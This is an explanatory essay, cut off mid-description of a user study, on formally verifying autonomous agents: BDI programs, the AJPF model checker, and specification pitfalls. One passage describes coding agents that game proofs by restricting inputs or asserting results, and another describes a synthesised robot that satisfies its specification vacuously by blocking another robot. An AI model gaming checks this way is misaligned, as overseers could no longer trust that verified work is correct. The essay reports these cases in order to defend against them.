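# Assuring autonomous agents when specifications and assumptions can be wrong

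## What a proof about an agent establishes and what it takes for granted

An autonomous agent is a computer system that decides for itself what to do and when to do it. Examples include robots that search collapsed buildings, satellites that correct their own orbits, and language-model agents, in which a large language model picks each next step and calls other software to carry it out. Assurance is justified confidence that such a system will behave acceptably in use, and also the work of gaining that confidence. Part of that work can be formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically, or by an exhaustive computer search, that the agent's program meets a precise written specification. Even if the proof is correct, the agent can fail because the specification described the wrong behaviour or the proof relied on a false assumption about the world.

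### Agents, specifications and environment models

The agent program is the code that repeatedly takes in observations, chooses among goals and plans, and acts. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) covers programs that explicitly represent the reasons for their choices. The most common such design is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, probably incomplete and possibly wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing and the plans it is carrying out to achieve them.

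Programmers write the plans as rules. One sample rule applies when an agent has the goal of eating and believes it has money but no food. The agent takes on the goal of going to the shop, buys food, takes on the goal of going home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. An engineer can tell from the rule why the agent went to the shop, which is hard to do with a neural network. But the rule adds the last belief without checking that the agent has eaten, so if the eating failed, the agent could carry on with a false belief.

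A specification is a precise statement of what the agent must do or must never do. For BDI agents, researchers usually write it in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". They add operators for beliefs, goals and intentions. For example, one property from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A model checker, a tool that explores every reachable state of a program or model, can test this property offline against the same code the agent will later run.

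The search needs an environment model, which specifies what observations the agent might receive and in what order. Fisher and colleagues make theirs as permissive as they can. They work out which perceptions could reach the program and let the checker try every combination. This means they don't have to model the physical world, but it also limits what they can conclude. For a search-and-rescue robot, they verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. That theorem holds even if the sensors miss a survivor under the rubble. They say openly that their guarantees cover the system's decisions and not its effects. They argue that no model of the real world is exact, and that we judge people in much the same way, by whether they competently chose the safest option they could see. That seems a reasonable limit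 for a proof, but someone else then has to establish how accurate the agent's beliefs are.

Verification checks whether software meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification meets the users' needs. Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, notes that both assume a clear specification, which engineers do not always have. The paper uses "assurance" as a broader, admittedly less precise term.

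### From the program to the need

Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for, has a compact notation for the whole argument. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in 1997, and Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes their conditions in full. They use three sets of statements:

- **R**, the requirements: what the customer wants to be true of the world.
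- **K**, the domain knowledge or domain assumptions: what is true of the world whatever the machine does.
- **S**, the specification: what the machine must do, in terms only of events and states that it shares with the world.

The engineers have to prove

K, S ⊢ R

which reads "from K and S together, R follows". They must also show that K and S do not contradict each other. As Jureta points out, anything at all follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so without this check an inconsistent S would count as a solution to every problem.

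*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement, R, as a condition on the environment. A specification, S, is a restricted kind of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. Separating S from R lets the programmer work from S alone, provided someone else has thought about the environment.

Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* illustrates this division with its running example, a car with an automatic handbrake. The requirement, R, is that the handbrake comes off when the motor speeds up. The specification refers only to two software variables, and requires the brake variable to be "off" when the motor-speed variable is "up". To derive the requirement from the specification, the engineer has to assume that each variable matches the physical thing it stands for. With those two assumptions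 in K, R follows by substitution. But what the driver really needs is for the brake to come off when they want to leave. Satisfying R meets that need only if another assumption holds, that the motor never speeds up unless someone presses the accelerator. That assumption fails on a hot day when the air conditioning starts and speeds up the motor, so the brake comes off even though nobody intends to leave.

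For an agent, the argument also requires that the program P satisfy S. If P satisfies S, K is true where the agent works, and K and S together imply R, then R will hold there.

Researchers have tended to take one half of this chain or the other for granted. Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, does not distinguish a specification from its implementation because, on Zave and Jackson's view, once engineers have found a suitable K and S, the rest is largely technical. By contrast, Winikoff finds that people who verify agents often take the specification as an input, written in some logic, without considering where it came from.

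It is also impossible to make the whole chain formal. Zave and Jackson ask engineers to validate the requirements R with the customer and the domain knowledge K against the environment, and by "validated" they mean "checked informally". University of Waterloo lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), *A reference model for requirements engineering*, similarly distinguish proving things about a model, which takes mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which takes empirical evidence.

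### Where the argument breaks

The familiar problem is a bug, which means that P does not satisfy S. Verification is meant to find bugs, and a failed verification attempt led Fisher and colleagues to one in a satellite's agent program. If a request to move arrived while the agent was dealing with a broken fuel line, the agent could try to go to two places at once.

An assumption failure is different because P and S can both be free of faults while K is false. Godfrey and colleagues describe an airliner that overran a runway after its software prevented the pilot from using reverse thrust. The requirement was that reverse thrust be available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. The designers assumed that an aircraft moves on the runway exactly when its wheels turn, and that the wheel sensors give pulses exactly when the wheels turn. So they specified that reverse thrust be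 available exactly when pulses arrive, which follows logically from the requirement and the assumptions. But the runway was wet, and the aircraft slid on a film of water without its wheels turning. Van Lamsweerde connects the example with an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw, but says only that the false assumption might have caused the incident.

K covers people and equipment as well as physics. A traffic light that never shows green in two crossing directions prevents collisions only if drivers obey it, cars work and the power stays on.

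In a specification failure, the agent meets its specification but still does not do what people needed. Sometimes the specification S is too weak to imply the requirement R. In other cases the proof succeeds but R leaves something out. In an example from the Waterloo slides, the requirement is that the gate at a level crossing must be down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is to lower the gate when a train is 200 metres away. The requirement follows if the gate takes ten seconds to come down and no train covers 200 metres in that time. But it can be met with a car still on the tracks, because no one wrote down that cars need time to clear them.

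Godfrey and colleagues list three repairs for when K, S ⊢ R fails: strengthen the specification S, strengthen the domain knowledge K, or weaken the requirement R. Strengthening K means assuming more, which is the easiest repair on paper but helps only if the extra assumption is true. A one-off proof that P satisfies S rules out bugs that would make P violate S, but it leaves K, S and R unchanged.

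### The waste-disposal robot

Winikoff illustrates these problems with a simple agent, a robot that moves about a square grid, collects rubbish and takes it to bins. The robot knows from the start where the bins are.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m(ℓ) | the amount of rubbish really at location ℓ |
| v(ℓ) | the robot's view of that amount, which may be "unknown" |
| h | the load: how much rubbish the robot is holding |
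| c | the capacity: the most it can hold, always above zero |

The robot has four actions. It can move to any location. It can sense, which copies the true amount at its current location into its view. It can pick up everything there, or as much as it has room for if that is less, which raises its load and lowers both m and v by the amount picked up. At a bin, it can drop everything it holds.

Its rules fit these actions together:

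- **Exploring.** If the robot does not know how much rubbish is at its location, it senses. If it holds nothing and its location is clean, it goes to a place where it knows there is rubbish or, failing that, to a place it knows nothing about. If it holds nothing and its view shows zero everywhere, it stops.
- **Picking up.** If it holds nothing and there is rubbish at its location, it picks up what it can.
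- **Moving to a bin.** If it holds rubbish and is not at a bin, it moves to one.
- **Dropping.** If it holds rubbish and is at a bin, it drops the load.

After every action it starts again from the top, with the goal of cleaning still in place. Winikoff first states that goal as v(ℓ) = 0 for every location ℓ, and at once adds that the robot should not be left holding anything. The full goal, G, is therefore

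h = 0, and v(ℓ) = 0 for every location ℓ.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, P is the set of rules and G serves as S. The requirement is surely a clean floor, m(ℓ) = 0 everywhere, but G does not mention m. Strictly, G is not even a specification in their sense, because S may refer only to what the machine and the world share, and v is private to the robot. Most properties of BDI agents have the same problem because they are about beliefs. Any conclusion about the floor needs the further premise that the robot's view matches the real amounts. Winikoff's informal proof that the rules achieve G relies on that premise without stating it, and also on there being at least one bin.

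### Winikoff's proposal

In 2010, Winikoff asked how much formal verification can contribute to assuring that agents behave correctly. He concluded that it has a key role but is too narrow on its own.

Part of Winikoff's evidence comes from outside agent research. Donald MacKenzie analysed roughly 1,100 deaths in computer-related accidents up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused over 90 percent of them, physical faults such as electromagnetic interference caused another 4 percent, and software bugs caused no more than 3 percent, or thirty deaths. Winikoff infers that checking code against its specification would have missed the other 97 percent. The figures are old and cover computer systems in general, and 28 of the thirty software deaths came from one failed missile interception in 1991. They are also a poor measure of what verification is worth, because they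 count only the accidents that happened despite whatever care engineers had already taken over the code. They support the more modest point that a great deal goes wrong outside the program.

Winikoff's remedy begins by broadening verification to include users, organisations and hardware. There was some precedent in work by John Rushby and colleagues, who had modelled a cockpit system and, separately, what pilots believe it is doing, then used a model checker to find where the two diverge.

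He would also combine proof with testing, because neither is enough alone. An earlier analysis had put the number of possible behaviours of a BDI agent above 10^100 for one regular tree of goals and plans only three levels deep, so tests can cover only a negligible fraction of them. Testing two sub-goals separately does not show that they work in sequence, because the first may leave the agent in a situation where nobody tested the second. Proofs can be combined, provided the result of one supplies the assumptions of the next. But a proof can rest on an assumption that its author never noticed, and running the program may expose it.

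Finally, Winikoff says the evidence should match the risk. He follows Daniel Jackson (not the Jackson of K, S and R), who treats dependability as a trade-off in which engineers choose the level and cost of evidence to suit the danger. Daniel Jackson also wants them to state properties in real-world terms, such as the radiation dose a patient receives rather than the dose the software computes. In effect, the argument must then establish R. Winikoff calls his scheme tentative and tried it only on the robot.

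### Layered and continuous evidence

Layered assurance uses different kinds of evidence for different parts of the argument. Fisher and colleagues divide a typical autonomous system into the agent that makes the high-level choices, the continuous control beneath it (an autopilot, for instance) and the hardware. They propose formal verification for the agent, mathematical analysis and simulated tests for the control, and tests in real environments for the hardware. The results depend on one another. For the satellite, control engineers might prove separately that a path-planning algorithm brings the craft onto its path, and the people verifying the agent can then assume that it does. The assumptions in K are therefore other teams' theorems or test reports, and a mistake in one undermines the proof that relies on it.

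Continuous assurance means renewing the evidence while the agent operates and after anything changes. Van Lamsweerde observes that assumptions about the world tend to go out of date. When one does, engineers must revise the specifications that depend on it. Chopra recommends monitoring after deployment because the implementation may be faulty anyway.

Runtime verification checks a running system's recorded events against a formal property. An assumption monitor reports when the environment no longer matches the model used in the proof. Winikoff takes the idea of monitoring assumptions from Rushby's work on adaptive systems. A fallback is a simpler behaviour, such as stopping, that takes over when the main agent is no longer reliable. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about the system to the evidence and assumptions behind it, and it needs revision whenever the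 evidence or assumptions change.

These issues matter more for language-model agents. Model checking gives strong guarantees for systems with explicit models, which these agents lack (*Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management*, 2026). *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead defines a safety envelope, which requires every state the agent could reach, under any policy it might generate, to be safe. According to the same paper, checking this directly for open-ended agents may be intractable or may succeed only vacuously. Godfrey and colleagues expect S itself to become informal for learned systems, along with K and R.

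The prospects are better for ordinary code. AI coding agents may make formal verification cheaper and let engineers apply it more widely, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). The saving is in proving the link between P and S, but a coding agent that writes its own specification can make that link too easy to prove. It can restrict the inputs to an easy case or add a rule that asserts the result, and the proof checker may then accept the argument. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore keeps the specification, every addition to the proof, and the evidence for each addition, and uses tests and independent audits to check whether the specification matches the task.

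## Model checking an agent program

Model checking is the traditional way to prove that a BDI agent's program P satisfies the specification S. Usually, an engineer builds a model of the program and a tool explores every state the model can reach. The result applies to the program only if the model matches it. Program model checking avoids this problem by exploring the executions of the real code. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) was the first comprehensive tool of this kind for BDI agents. *Model checking agent programming languages* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) describes it in detail. Engineers still use AJPF. For example, *Safe-ROS* (2025) applies it to a BDI agent that acts as the safety component of a robot.

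### An agent written in Gwendolen

AJPF works best on languages, such as Gwendolen, whose interpreters are built with a Java toolkit called the Agent Infrastructure Layer. A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is usually a new goal or belief. The guard lists what the agent must or must not believe for the plan to apply. The body is a list of steps, which can add or remove beliefs, take on goals, or send a command such as "move" to the control software.

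Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, wrote short Gwendolen programs for two rescue robots. One searches a grid for a person buried in rubble and the other digs the person out. The lifting robot's plans amount to this:

- If a message reports a person at some square, believe it.
- On coming to believe that a person is at a square, take on the goal of freeing them.
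- To free them, go to the square if not already there.
- Once there, lift rubble for as long as there is no belief that the person is clear of it.
- When the rubble is clear, lift the person, and then add the belief that they are free.

### The property language

AJPF's properties use linear temporal logic, in which a formula describes a run, a possibly infinite sequence of program states. The program satisfies the formula if every possible run does. AJPF adds operators that refer to the agent's internal state.

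| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| □φ ("always") | φ holds now and in every later state |
| ◇φ ("eventually") | φ holds now or in some later state |
| **B**(a, f) | agent a believes f, meaning that f follows from its stored beliefs and rules |
| **G**(a, f) | f is one of a's goals |
| **I**(a, f) | f is one of a's goals and a has selected a plan for it |
| **A**(a, f) | the last action that changed the environment was f, performed by a |
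| **P**(f) | f is an observation that holds in the environment |

Engineers combine these with "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The language is deliberately simple. It cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs, and it has no "for all", so a claim about every square on a three-by-three grid needs nine separate clauses. It also has no measure of time, so "eventually" sets no deadline. Deadlines matter a good deal for vehicles on a motorway. In a later paper, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, Louise Dennis describes using AJPF to check the agents' decisions in a convoy of self-driving vehicles and a different checker, UPPAAL, to check timing. The timing check needed a simplified model of the agent that left out much of the code for handling unexpected events.

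### How the search works

Java PathFinder, the tool that AJPF extends, is a Java virtual machine that can save a program's state as it runs, then return to that state and try a different execution path.

1. The virtual machine runs the agent through one reasoning cycle, in which it takes in observations, selects a plan and carries out a step.
2. The environment, which is also a Java program, chooses the agent's next observations at random. An ordinary virtual machine would pick one set. This one treats the random choice as a branch and eventually tries every set.
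3. After each cycle, AJPF checks the property. It represents the property as a Büchi automaton, a small state machine that reads infinite runs, and it looks for a run that makes the property false.
4. The virtual machine compares the new state with the states it has already seen. If it finds a match, it abandons that path and returns to the last branch with untried options.
5. If a run violates the property, AJPF returns that run as a counterexample. If no branches remain, the property holds on every run.

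Besides saving time, state matching lets the checker test "eventually" properties. An "eventually" property fails only on a run where the event never happens, and no tool can follow such a run to its end. But if the program has finitely many states, a run that never ends must revisit one of them, so the checker only has to find a loop.

To get more matches, the designers set the tool to ignore variables such as counters, which differ between otherwise identical states. They also check properties only at the end of a reasoning cycle, which saves work but misses any condition that holds only in the middle of a cycle.

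### One property, worked through

Suppose the lifting robot has come to believe that there is a trapped person at some square. We would like it to do something about it:

□( **B**(lifter, human) ⇒ ◇( **I**(lifter, free) ∨ **B**(lifter, free) ) )

At all times, if the lifter believes it knows where a person is, then eventually it either intends to free them or believes they are free. The published formula omits the outer □. Read literally, it would apply only to the start of the run, before any message has arrived, and would be trivially true.

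On branches where no message arrives, the left-hand side is false and the robot isn't required to do anything. When a message arrives, the robot adds the belief, which triggers the goal, and the intention operator becomes true once the robot selects a plan for that goal. Dennis and colleagues verified that the robot always selects a plan after receiving a message.

They could not verify the more useful property that the lifter will eventually believe the person is free. On one branch, the sensors never report that the rubble is clear. The robot lifts rubble, observes nothing new, and returns to a state it has already been in, so it can go on lifting for ever. That loop is a counterexample, but it isn't a bug in the program. To get the stronger result, the engineers have to assume that whenever the lifter intends to free someone, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. Under that assumption,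 a message from the searcher leads the lifter to believe the person is free.

### What published verifications found and cost

The rescue robots were written as an illustration. The same 2018 paper also covers satellite software that its programmers had not written with verification in mind. The satellites had to take up positions in a formation and switch fuel lines if a thruster failed. These are some of the results, from a laptop with 8 GB of memory:

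| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| With no faults, and if planning and movement succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, when one thruster can break but switching fuel lines repairs it | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| When any of three thrusters can break, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
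| If the other satellites respond, the lead satellite eventually believes they have formed a line | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| If they respond, then whenever the leader believes they are in a square it eventually believes they are in a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The time needed to model check an agent program depends on both the number of states and how long each one takes to generate. Some agent code generates states slowly because it does a lot of logical inference for each one.

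Model checking found faults that earlier tests had missed. The team had tested the software in simulation, with a "gremlin" program that inserted hardware failures, and on physical satellite models in a laboratory. The missed faults occurred when information changed unusually fast. For example, a thruster might break after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre, or a repaired thruster might report a second fault. The programmers added plans to deal with these cases. Finding them seems to me the strongest practical argument for the method, since few testers would think to try those sequences.

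Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, checked a simulated taxi that moves about a grid. The property they checked requires that, when a collision is unavoidable, the taxi choose a direction that would cause low damage if there is one, and otherwise a direction that would cause moderate damage if there is one. AJPF verified this over 25,465 states, with a longest path of 444 steps. The scenario had one ride, one starting square and three fixed obstacles. The search covered the possible damage ratings of those obstacles, so it is good evidence about how the agent ranks damage, but it is no evidence about other street layouts or about moving obstacles, which the simulation did not have.

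### State explosion

These are small programs, and the reason is state explosion: the number of states grows exponentially as the system gets bigger.

Louise Dennis gives a simple example of an agent with two plans, to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. Each observation is either present or absent, so there are four cases to check. When there is both an obstacle and a path, the agent will drive on if the programmer has given the plans the wrong priority. According to Dennis, errors found by model checking typically involve several things happening at once, as this one does. Leaving combinations out of the check is therefore risky.

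An agent with n independent true-or-false observations has 2ⁿ possible inputs at each step. Four observations give 16 inputs, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Any of these inputs can occur at every step, so after k steps there are 2ⁿᵏ possible histories. State matching merges many of them, but often too many remain to check.

The satellite team had to simplify its model. It assumed that reasoning takes no time, so observations could change only when the agent acted. In the second result in the table, only one thruster could break, because allowing for failures in the other two made the automaton too large to build in a reasonable time. The paper lists the inputs for each proof, so a reader can see what the engineers left out. Engineers can also rule out combinations they consider impossible, though each exclusion is another assumption about the world.

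The state space also grows with the number of agents. Dennis and colleagues found that this growth was exponential in their 2011 experiments with simple auctions and task-sharing. One way to avoid exploring all the agents together is to check each one alone, against every message it might receive, and then combine the results by ordinary proof. For the rescue team, one check shows that the searcher sends a message whenever it believes it has found someone, and another shows that the lifter acts on any such message it receives. If messages always arrive, the two results together show that the lifter eventually believes the person is free.

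The agent's own choices also multiply the possible behaviours. The more than 10¹⁰⁰ behaviours in the analysis Winikoff cited are paths through the program, but a model checker explores states, of which there can be far fewer. For example, ten two-way choices in a row make 1,024 paths through only 31 states if the two options of each choice lead to different states and then rejoin. However, BDI agents tend to keep a record of earlier events. If each choice leaves a different belief behind, the paths never rejoin and the checker has to follow all of them.

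### Translating the agent for a faster checker

AJPF is slow even when the state space is small. Dennis and colleagues compared it with earlier work that checked the same property of two rubbish-collecting robots. The earlier team had translated the agents into the input language of SPIN, a widely used model checker, and into Java for an older version of Java PathFinder.

| Method | States | Time |
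|---|---|---|
| Translation into SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| Translation into Java, older Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF needed far fewer states than SPIN but took well over a second on each, while SPIN processed about 5,000 a second. Each step in AJPF runs many Java instructions inside a virtual machine that itself runs on another virtual machine.

If the agent program is translated for the model checker, the proof is about the translation rather than the original program. Each agent language also needs its own translator, which is tedious to write and easy to get wrong, and the resulting models are hard for people to read. AJPF does not entirely remove this problem, because someone still has to write an interpreter for each language. Dennis and colleagues say they did not prove that their interpreter for GOAL, another agent language, matches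 the language's published definition. But when the robot runs on the same interpreter that the checker used, there is no second version of the program that might differ from the original.

A compromise is to have AJPF generate the states once and export them to SPIN or to PRISM, a checker that also handles probabilities. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) reviews this work and reports that PRISM performed much better than AJPF, but that the largest example had only 408 states.

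Another approach is to design the agent language so that it translates easily into the model checker's input, as *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) does for PRISM. The language treats goals as a kind of belief and lets the agent handle all its new events in one cycle, so there is less to represent in the model. However, the engineer has to supply probabilities for the observations and for the outcomes of actions, and those probabilities become assumptions of the proof.

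Yang and Holvoet's software automatically translates a program written in their own language, vGOAL, for two fast checkers, NuSMV and Storm. They give a proof that the translation preserves the program's behaviour. The software builds the model with the same decision procedure that the running agent uses, which makes the old objection to translation much weaker.

The test case was three warehouse robots that carry workpieces between stations. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states, and building and checking it in NuSMV took about a minute and a half. With three deliveries per robot, it had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours. Building the model took about 94 percent of that time, so a faster checker would have saved little time.

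The paper also offers a shortcut that replaces the large problem with eleven smaller ones, which cut the total time to about 25 minutes. A theorem in the paper shows that the program is faulty if the shortcut finds an error, but the program may still be faulty if the shortcut finds none. The shortcut is therefore a good way to look for bugs before running the full check.

System designers can help by keeping the part that needs checking small. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a design in which a BDI agent makes the high-level choices and machine learning is limited to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in images. Its example is a rover that inspects drums of radioactive waste. The system had not been built when it was proposed in 2022, so the paper shows where AJPF would fit but not how well it would work.

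### Why the properties are about beliefs

Most of these theorems stop at what the agent believes, intends or does, and leave the accuracy of its beliefs to other methods. The people who developed the method defend this as a deliberate choice. An ordinary safety property has the form □¬bad: nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □**B**¬bad, which they explain as the agent never believing that something bad happens. (The formula is a little stronger than the explanation, since an agent with no opinion either way satisfies only the explanation.)

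Dennis and colleagues prefer to keep the environment permissive and add assumptions one at a time as written premises. One reason is that the assumptions in a detailed model of the world end up deep in its code, where the people relying on the proof, and sometimes the modellers themselves, may not notice them.

In the searching robot example, AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will actually find the person, the team added three premises: the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. An automatic prover then derived the result for a three-by-three grid, and the proof fails without the third premise. The second premise is also important because the robot's plan records that it is at the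 new square before sending the command to move. If a wheel jammed, the robot would come to believe it had searched the whole grid without having moved.

The other reason has to do with blame. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher and colleagues distinguish an agent that causes danger by accident, because its beliefs about the world were wrong, from one that knew of the danger and went ahead. They think the second is worse and is the one a proof should exclude. Their general rule is that an agent must not intend to achieve something it believes will eventually lead to a bad outcome. AJPF cannot check the rule in that form because its belief operator accepts only simple statements, so engineers have to check particular cases.

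In safety arguments for certifying aircraft, engineers usually assume that the pilot, given the right information, will try to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely examine that assumption. When an agent program replaces the pilot, they can examine it. One study checked an agent for an unmanned aircraft against three of the UK's Rules of the Air. One of these rules requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The verified property is that whenever the agent believes something is approaching head-on, it believes its own direction is to the right. Because this property covers only the agent's beliefs, other evidence has to show that the aircraft can detect the intruder and that it actually turns.

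I think the defence correctly describes what a model checker can reasonably prove, but it makes the choice of property very important. An agent whose program has no rule for adding the belief that it is in danger will always satisfy "never believes it is in danger", even when it is in danger. A property that requires a positive belief before a risky action is much harder to satisfy through ignorance.

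Dennis and colleagues describe a car that may accelerate only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front, so it does not accelerate if it has no information. Another team had already used the equations of motion to prove that a formula for the safe distance prevents collisions. That proof can be combined with the proof that the car follows its rule, provided that the car's belief agrees with the formula and the measurements used in the formula are correct.

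## Writing a specification and testing whether it says what is meant

Someone has to write the property that a model checker checks, and this is hard even for a program as small as Winikoff's waste-disposal robot. The usual pattern for a goal is ◇φ, "eventually φ". With the robot's goal G filled in, it becomes

◇( h = 0, and v(ℓ) = 0 for every location ℓ )

This formula has three faults. First, it is too strong, because agents often work in places where they cannot always succeed. A path may be blocked, or the robot may be unable to carry enough fuel to reach a distant corner. No program could then satisfy the formula, so engineers would learn nothing about the quality of their program from a failed proof.

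The specification is also too weak, because "eventually" sets no deadline. Winikoff compares the robot with a printer queue, where a missing deadline hardly matters because the pages come out soon enough as long as the queue never deadlocks. But a cleaning robot or a factory scheduler can take far too long without deadlocking.

Finally, the formula refers to the robot's view of the amount of rubbish, v, instead of the real amount, m. Winikoff expects engineers to notice this if they begin with the claim that matters to the user and work down to the software.

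### Requiring success only where success is possible

To repair the first fault, Winikoff turns to dynamic logic, which has formulas about what is true after an action. He first writes the simple requirement as I ⇒ [P]G, and then adds a condition:

(I ∧ ∃α ∈ Act\*. [α]G) ⇒ [P]G

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | the assumptions about the starting state |
| Act\* | every finite sequence of the robot's actions, of any length |
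| ∃α ∈ Act\* | there is at least one such sequence, called α |
| [α]G | after the robot performs α, the goal G must hold |
| P | the robot's program |
| [P]G | after the program runs, G must hold |

In words, the formula means that if the starting assumptions hold and some sequence of actions would achieve the goal, the program must achieve it. If a wall cuts the robot off from the only rubbish, no sequence works, so the left-hand side of the formula is false and the robot has not broken its specification. But if the robot could have cleaned everything by refuelling first, and instead set off with a nearly empty tank and got stuck, it has failed because a successful sequence existed.

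In standard dynamic logic, the right-hand side, [P]G, is also true when P never finishes, because it only requires G to hold afterwards if P does finish. A robot that drove in circles for ever would meet the specification, so the engineer has to prove separately that the program stops.

Winikoff illustrates a deeper problem with two doors, one of which hides a large prize. The agent may open only one. Opening the right door wins the prize, so "success is possible" is true and the formula requires the agent to win. But the agent has no way of knowing which door is right, so no program can win every time. The robot would be in the same position if it had fuel for one trip and two unexplored corners, only one of which contained rubbish.

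The formula wrongly lets α depend on facts the agent cannot see. Each arrangement of the doors has a winning action, but no single way of choosing wins in both. A fair condition would require one strategy, based only on what the agent has observed, that succeeds in all the situations the agent cannot tell apart. Winikoff thinks representing the agent's information can fix the formula, but he does not do it. He also suspects that the longer formula is harder to verify than ◇φ, but he had not tested this.

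### Putting a limit on "eventually"

A fixed deadline would not suit the robot, because a reasonable time depends on how much rubbish there is and where it lies. Winikoff therefore compares the robot with an ideal one. Let cost(α) be the cost of a sequence of actions, such as the distance travelled, and let α₀ be the cheapest sequence that achieves the goal from a given start. The program is good enough, for some chosen factor N, if

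cost(P) ≤ N × cost(α₀)

With N = 2, the robot may travel twice as far as the ideal robot would.

A robot that stops at once satisfies this bound because it has travelled no distance, so the engineer must require success as well. Winikoff's full definition also mishandles the "where possible" condition. If nothing can achieve the goal, every sequence counts as a solution, including doing nothing. The shortest solution then has a distance of zero, so a robot that tries and fails breaks the bound.

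Correcting the goal from v to m causes another problem. If the floor is already clean, the ideal robot does not have to move, but a real one has to look around before it knows that. On a two-by-two grid, looking around takes at least three moves, which is more than N times zero for any factor N. As with the two doors, the comparison should be with the best robot that starts with the same information.

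Winikoff measured distances instead of verifying the bound. He ran the robot from every starting state of a two-by-two grid within set limits. Each square held 0 to 3 units of rubbish, which gives 256 arrangements. With 14 combinations of capacity (1 to 4) and initial load, four starting squares, and one to four bins, there were 57,344 starting states. The robot began with no knowledge of the rubbish.

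| Version of the robot | Average distance | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 6.18 | 3 | 26 |
| Keeps collecting until it is full | 6.23 | 3 | 26 |
| Goes to the nearest suitable square | 5.35 | 3 | 26 |
| Both changes | 5.25 | 3 | 26 |

Collecting until full on its own slightly increased the average distance, even though it seems like an obvious improvement. With the original program, about 93 percent of the starting states needed a distance of 10 or less, and about 99 percent needed 17 or less. Only four states needed 26, so random tests would probably miss them. On a three-by-two grid, the original program's average distance was 14.6, but its longest was 56, which occurred in four of 917,504 cases.

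These figures give a true worst case for a small grid, which a handful of tests would not, but they do not show whether the robot is efficient. In the four worst states, the robot can carry only one unit at a time. It starts in the corner farthest from the only bin, already carrying one unit, and has nine more to fetch. The first delivery takes two moves and the other nine take 24 in total, so an ideal robot would also travel 26. A specification that capped the distance at 20 would reject even that ideal robot.

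### When an agent makes its own condition false

A specification of the form "if this condition holds, the agent succeeds" is satisfied whenever the condition is false. That is reasonable when something outside the agent's control makes the condition false. But an agent often has some influence over the condition, and it can then satisfy the specification by making the condition false.

The rescue robot that lifts rubble could satisfy its specification without freeing the person. Its engineers proved that if the robot eventually believes the rubble is clear, it eventually believes the person is free. If a faulty plan left the robot's arm in front of its camera, the robot would never believe the rubble was clear. The property would still hold, because its condition was never met, even though the person was still trapped.

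Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, show this happening in reactive synthesis, where a tool builds a program from an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the system. Their example has two robots in a six-cell maze. The robot under design must keep returning to the upper left and lower right corners. The other robot, which the designers do not control, has to keep visiting the remaining two corners. Both have to pass through the same two middle cells. The designers assume that the other robot will keep visiting its corners, because otherwise it could park in the middle and block the way forever.

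They gave this problem to a synthesis tool called slugs. In the resulting strategy, the robot waits for the other one to move up, drives into the lower left corner and stays there. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false, which satisfies the specification even though neither robot does its job. According to Majumdar and colleagues, synthesis tools regularly produce strategies like this.

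To fix this, they require the strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that at every point the system can reach, the environment must still have some way to fulfill its assumption. Their algorithm finds such a strategy if one exists, and its running time grows with the square of the number of states, like that of the usual method. With such a strategy, the robot waits for the other to pass, and both keep visiting their corners.

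Non-conflict cannot be written as a property of single runs, because it depends on what could still happen at each point as well as what does happen. AJPF's property language describes single runs, so engineers who use it need to check non-conflict another way. One option is to write conditions only about the starting state, as Winikoff's formula does, because the agent cannot change it afterward. For conditions that have to hold throughout a run, engineers need to check whether any of the agent's own actions could break them.

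### How well people read specifications

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested how well people, including experts, catch such faults by careful reading. In their experiment, reported in *STL*, 62 adults judged specifications written in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical measurements and time limits to operators such as "always" and "eventually". Some participants were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups in formal methods.

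The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case showed a starting position and a specification that limited the blue team's plans. The participant had to choose one of three answers:

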